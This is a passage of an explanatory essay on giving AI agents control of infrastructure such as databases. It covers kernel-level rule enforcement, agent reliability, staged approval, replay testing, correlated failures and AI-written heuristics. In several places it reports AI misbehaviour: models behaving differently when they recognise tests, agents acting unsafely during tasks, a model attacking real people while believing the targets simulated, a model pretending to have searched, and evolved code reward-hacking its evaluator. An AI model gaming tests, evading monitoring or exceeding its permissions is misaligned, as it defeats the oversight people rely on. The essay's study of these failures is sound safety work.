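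Even among the observable rules, only 26% were exact enough to enforce as written, naming all the commands and files they applied to. A program would need to know the project to enforce another 64%, and the current task to enforce 9%. For example, to enforce "run the full test suite before committing", a program must know which command runs the tests, whether they passed, and whether anyone has edited the code since. For a database, enforcing "don't touch production during the freeze" requires a list of everything that counts as production.

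ActPlane has an agent translate each rule into a precise form, then enforces that form in the operating system's kernel. The translated test rule in effect blocks any commit unless the test command has succeeded since the last change to a source file. ActPlane attaches labels to programs and files and passes them on whenever one affects another, so it can still apply a rule when the agent acts through a script. Filters that read only the agent's direct requests miss such cases. An agent can add rules for itself, but it can't weaken the ones loaded before it started.

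Zheng and colleagues tested this on 190 recorded sequences of agent work, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, compared with 34–40% for three methods that check the agent's requests. When ActPlane explained which rule the agent had broken, the agent then complied in 98% of the detected cases, compared with 31% when it gave only a refusal. Most of the remaining errors came from the translation, which made some rules so narrow that they missed violations and others so broad that they stopped legitimate work. Detection rose to 95% after one round of corrections, but Zheng and colleagues measured this by re-running the cases that had prompted the corrections.

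In a separate test of 361 office and administration tasks, agents behaved unsafely in 106 without ActPlane. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. Some of the 28 it missed involved changes made inside another service, including a database. At the kernel level, a command that deletes a table can look like ordinary network traffic to the database server. Administrators therefore have to protect the shop's old orders through the database's own permissions, by withholding the right to delete.

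Some rules, such as "don't do anything the customer would regret", may be impossible to enforce exactly. Steinder and Franke note that traditional security policies use formal languages, in which a program can always work out whether an action is allowed. No such language yet exists for judging the meaning of prompts and agents' messages. Current tools often use another language model as the judge, which makes the safeguard as unpredictable as the agent. But permissions can rule out many of the worst infrastructure outcomes, such as a dropped table, without any judgment about meaning.

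### How reliable agents are now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how well the company's own coding agents do research work. Without human help, their estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

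An agent can fail a task without causing a severe regression. Serving code that doesn't work may never get past its tests, and an agent that fails to diagnose a problem may leave the system as it was. So a 75% failure rate doesn't mean that three in four changes would cause an outage, and a 79% success rate doesn't show what happened in the other 21%. The harm depends on the type of failure, since missing a warning wastes time while intervening in a healthy run may ruin it.

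The gap between monitoring and serving code still matters because monitoring is mostly reading, while serving code is itself infrastructure. If the gap holds elsewhere, agents are much better at the part of an incident that needs the fewest safeguards. However, OpenAI's figures cover its own tasks and staff, and The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report left out uncertain outcomes.

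### Advise, act with approval, act within limits

Because reliability differs so much between tasks, it makes sense to hand over control in stages, separately for each type of action. At first the agent only reads the shop's logs and suggests an index, which an engineer creates. Later the agent may create each index after an engineer approves it. Eventually it may create indexes without approval, within limits such as a maximum size and a ban on creating them during busy hours, with automatic comparison and removal.

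The rule of three gives a rough idea of how long this takes. After 300 index changes without a severe regression, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. That rate may be acceptable for an index that the database can drop, but the estimate doesn't apply to deletions. The count should restart whenever the model changes.

The usual objection to the approval stage is that people stop reading what they approve. If an agent asks an engineer for 100 approvals a day and one request in 500 is harmful, the engineer sees a harmful request about once every five days. Checking each request for two minutes would take more than three hours a day, so the engineer would be strongly tempted to approve requests without reading them.

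ActPlane intervened in 16% of the tasks that were safe without it, so if each intervention required approval, most requests could be unnecessary. If 1 in 1,000 of a company's tasks was unsafe, then at the benchmark's rates, 100,000 tasks would produce 74 justified requests and about 16,000 unnecessary ones, or more than 200 unnecessary requests for each justified one. Better rules would reduce the number of unnecessary requests, but few engineers would stay alert with even a tenth as many.

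There is little direct evidence on human approval of agents' actions. Steinder and Franke call human involvement necessary but present no data on how well reviewers perform. The nearest evidence in this field comes from Meta's ServiceLab, where developers gave no clear answer to 28% of the warnings about their own code changes. This shows that people leave some automated warnings unresolved, but not that they approve harmful changes.

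Companies can reduce the problem by letting the agent make changes without approval when the system can reverse them quickly and automatically. They can then require approval only for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting data or restarting a service that has no spare copy. The shop's engineer might then see five requests a week instead of 500, and could spend 20 minutes on each in less than two hours.

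A company can also measure whether its reviewers are paying attention by mixing known harmful proposals into the real ones and discarding them even if someone approves them. If reviewers approve 8 of 20 planted proposals, they are catching only about 60% of harmful proposals, and the company should keep tighter limits on what the agent can do.

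## Where the assumptions fail for more capable AI systems

Handing over control in stages makes sense only if an agent's record at one stage predicts how it will behave at the next. Database engineers rarely had to question this, because a query optimizer treats a test query like a live one. They could also judge most results by running time, and they had an old optimizer to return to. A capable AI system may behave differently when it is being tested, its results may be harder to judge, and there may be no older system to return to.

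### When the controller can recognize a test

A query optimizer receives a query, some statistics and its settings. These inputs don't show whether a user is waiting for the answer, and the optimizer couldn't use that information anyway. A language model processes everything it is given, including details that make a situation look staged.

In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). It does not show that the model was sure it was being evaluated or acted differently as a result.

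The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in real work. If the model wondered whether it was being tested just as often in real sessions, its suspicion wouldn't distinguish tests from real use, and the test could still be representative. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task, which would also arise in real use, from suspicion caused by the test environment, which would not. To tell them apart, AISI uses records of its own staff's work with a coding agent.

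Models can often distinguish tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real sessions. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. These scores measure an ability that models were asked to use, and a model that has it may never consider whether it is being tested while repairing a database.

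The evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is weaker. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports on a test built to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying the test was part of a benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% and 53%). The post calls the work "very tentative", and the model was told about the benchmark instead of working it out. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of audit records that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little idea of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

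Even a modest change in behavior when an agent recognizes a test would matter for rare failures. Thirty thousand clean runs normally rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the agent recognized those runs as tests and behaves differently elsewhere, they put no limit on its failure rate in live work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model spoke so often about being tested. Mistaking a real situation for a test is also dangerous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that attempted an attack on real people. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated.

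### How far replaying real work helps

The best reply is to test the model on real work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a chosen user message and had a new model write the next response.

A language model used as a detector classified 98.9–100% of records from ordinary tests as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of test awareness, replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. Replay therefore removes most of the difference between tests and real conversations, at least for chat.

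The replays also forecast how often models would misbehave after release. For types of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half between models, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But across all 20 types, they were no better on average than assuming no change. The worst forecast, for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, was too low by a factor of 21. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the replay system and the live one.

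An agent that runs infrastructure is harder to replay, because each command depends on the state of the servers and may change it. Testing a new model on the live servers would risk the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the servers' responses in about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. At first, a judge model mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. Giving the imitating model a copy of the code from the right date, records of past commands and read-only access to some services raised this to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. A production database with live customers has more state to imitate than a code repository, and nobody has shown that the method works there. Even a perfect replay would cover only a sample of cases, so it could miss very rare failures.

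Live monitoring avoids the problem of representativeness because it is applied to the real work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that companies typically use one advanced model to review another's actions and written reasoning. But the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Monitoring can also be too slow to stop a fast deletion. Permissions are more dependable in such cases because they work the same way whatever the agent believes about its situation.

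### Outcomes without a single number

Calculating the regression ratio r requires two running times for the same job. An incident doesn't produce a clear number to compare, and engineers can't get a second run by replaying the outage with a person in charge.

Suppose an agent restores the online shop in 5 minutes by discarding 200 unfinished orders, while an engineer would have taken 20 minutes and kept them. Based on time alone, r is 5/20 = 0.25, an excellent result. If each minute of downtime costs the shop $1,000, the agent saved $15,000, so it did better only if a lost order costs less than $75. If it also erased the logs needed to diagnose the fault, the same outage may happen again. The company cannot use a formula to determine in advance which of these losses to count.

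Strict limits, such as no lost orders, no deleted logs and service back within 30 minutes, work well for harms that someone has thought of, and engineers can argue that a few of them cover most of what matters. Letting the agent choose what to measure is riskier. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that Claude Mythos 5 succeeded on some software tasks that no public model it had evaluated had solved, but chose poorly which measures of success to focus on in a more open-ended research task.

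A single success rate also doesn't show whether the agent is reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

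That drop is about what chance would produce. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering correctly each time would get all four answers right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. If it instead always failed on the same 3% of families, its consistent score would still be 97%. The errors were therefore mostly scattered, and the five best models solved every family at least once in four tries. Scattered errors are hard to test for, because an agent that performs a repair correctly today may fail at the same repair tomorrow. A query optimizer, by contrast, normally chooses the same plan when given the same query, statistics and settings.

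The 86% figure is not a forecast for server work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting images.

*EarthRecord* (2026), another benchmark, found a different pattern when it asked models 226 questions about changes in land use, three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, wrong all three times on 20, and inconsistent on 13. Most of its failures were repeatable, so a single test would have exposed them. GPT-6 Luna was inconsistent on 100 questions. Based on these counts, if Opus 5.5 answered a question correctly in one test, there was about a 4% chance that it got the same question wrong on another pass. For GPT-6 Luna, the chance was 54%. A team can measure this for its own agent by repeating each test a few times, which costs little compared with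 an outage.

### When no competent baseline remains

A gate that rejects a learned plan needs a fallback. An AI system may eventually do work that no heuristic could, such as tracing a fault through 200 connected services and writing the repair, and switching the system off would then leave the fault unrepaired.

A fallback only has to keep the harm tolerable, so it doesn't have to do the same job as the system it replaces. An online shop could stop taking payments but save customers' baskets, or show a fixed list of bestsellers when its recommendation system fails. This approach follows the logic of Simplex, but it fails where stopping would itself be the disaster, as with a hospital's records system.

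A company can also keep the previous version of the AI as its baseline. That version has a record in live work, but it may share the new version's weaknesses. The company depends on the supplier to keep offering the old version, and suppliers retire services, as Microsoft did with the service behind QO-Advisor.

People are the other obvious fallback, if they can still do the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation removes operators' routine practice and leaves them with the hardest cases. If ten engineers used to handle 200 incidents a year and an agent takes over 95% of them, each engineer will handle an average of one a year.

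The evidence on skill loss comes from other professions. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact after years of automation, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognizing a failed instrument.

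Running servers is much more like those mental tasks than like hand-flying, so the pilots' results are discouraging. Neither study shows how fast a database administrator would lose the skill. Regular practice should help, and engineers could get it by handling a share of real incidents without the agent. The company would then accept slower repairs on those incidents to keep its fallback working.

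### Many copies of one model

Suppose 1,000 databases each have their own agent, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake in a given month. If the mistakes are independent, about one database a month needs repair. But if all the agents are copies of one model, the same unfamiliar warning message could mislead them all at once. If this happens once in 1,000 months, the average is still one damaged database a month. A team that can restore five databases a day would handle the independent failures easily, but would need 200 days to recover from the shared one.

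Tuned heuristics have shared flaws too. For example, every PostgreSQL installation is prone to choosing nested loops when they are slow. But administrators have had decades to learn about this flaw, and their databases hold different data, so the bad plans appear at different times. Agents can also interfere with each other. If 1,000 agents detect the same slow network and each restarts its database, the restarts may overload the storage system they share.

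Using models from different companies as agent and reviewer may help less than it seems. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgments with people's in published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. Those experiments are far from operations work, but the result is a reason to doubt calculations that multiply two error rates as if the errors were independent. If an agent gets 5% of changes wrong and an independent reviewer misses 10% of those, 0.5% of all changes go wrong unnoticed. If the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the agent and misses 60%, the figure is 3%.

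Staggered updates help against a bad new version because the company can stop the rollout after the first few databases fail, but they don't help when every version in use has the same flaw. Limits on how many databases agents may restart or change at once work in both cases.

### Having AI write the heuristic instead

A company can avoid many of these problems by having an AI model write a better heuristic instead of letting it run the system. Engineers then review, test and freeze the code.

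*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system for improving code with language models. Engineers supply a working program and an evaluator that scores it automatically. Language models propose changes to the code, the evaluator runs and scores each new version, and AlphaEvolve builds further changes on the promising ones.

AlphaEvolve produced a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. When a machine runs out of one resource, its other resources can go unused. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 32 GB free, so the job would leave 24 GB that no other job could use. Machine B has 8 cores and 12 GB free, so the job would leave 4 cores and 4 GB for a smaller job. A good rule picks B. AlphaEvolve's rule is a short function that scores such choices, and Google reported that it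 recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read and debug it.

*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports similar success in ten case studies, where the AI-written algorithms include a load balancer 13 times faster than the best human design and a method that cuts cloud costs by 35%. *AIChilles* (2026) cites AdaEvolve, a system that scored 12–60% above the best human programs on four tasks. According to *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), performance problems suit this approach because people can check the solutions relatively easily, often in a simulator, before using them on a live system.

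Freezing the code an AI writes restores most of the conditions the database safeguards relied on. The AI never needs access to production, and the scoring function it wrote can only rank machines, so the function can't delete anything. The function can't suspect that it is being tested, and it always gives the same answer to the same input, so engineers can replay a month of recorded jobs and trust that it would have made the same choices in production. If it does harm, they can reinstall the old function, which still works because nobody has to remember how to run it by hand.

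But the search can still exploit the evaluator. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, warns that evolved rules can overfit the evaluator and that several studies report *reward hacking*, in which a program raises its score without doing the job better. For example, a placement rule might treat the exact job sizes in the simulator as special cases. It would then do well in the test and poorly elsewhere, much like a model that recognizes when it is being tested, although the rule has no such awareness.

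The optimizer's curse is a problem here too. If a search tries 1,000 versions that are no better than the original, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the best version will appear to be about 0.65 points better, which is nearly as large as the gain Google reported. Testing the winner once on new data removes this bias, and Google says that measurements after deployment confirmed its simulator results.

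Rare severe regressions are harder to remove, because a frozen heuristic can still cause them while improving average performance. Suppose a rule packs jobs more tightly and so needs 1% fewer machines. Once a quarter, the jobs on some machines all need their peak memory at once, and the operating system kills several jobs. An evaluator that counts only machines would rate the rule an improvement, and a reviewer could read every line of the code without seeing the problem. AIChilles automatically searches for hidden weaknesses in AI-written systems code, as REGUARD does for learned controllers. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) covers the design and certification of robust heuristics written by language models.

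A frozen rule also can't adapt. *DSevolve* (2026), on factory scheduling, notes that the rule with the best average performance may not suit every situation, and that running a new search after each disruption takes too long. It builds a library of AI-written rules in advance and trains a model to choose among them as conditions change. That model is itself a learned controller, so it needs a gate and a fallback, just as a model that picks hints does.

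The approach works best for decisions that recur often and whose results can be scored, so it suits job placement much better than incidents. AI can still write scripts in advance for some incidents, such as one that moves the shop's old logs to separate storage when less than 10% of the disk is free. Engineers can test that script on a copy and run it every night. When something fails that nobody anticipated, they have no script and must choose between using an agent and relying on whoever is on call.
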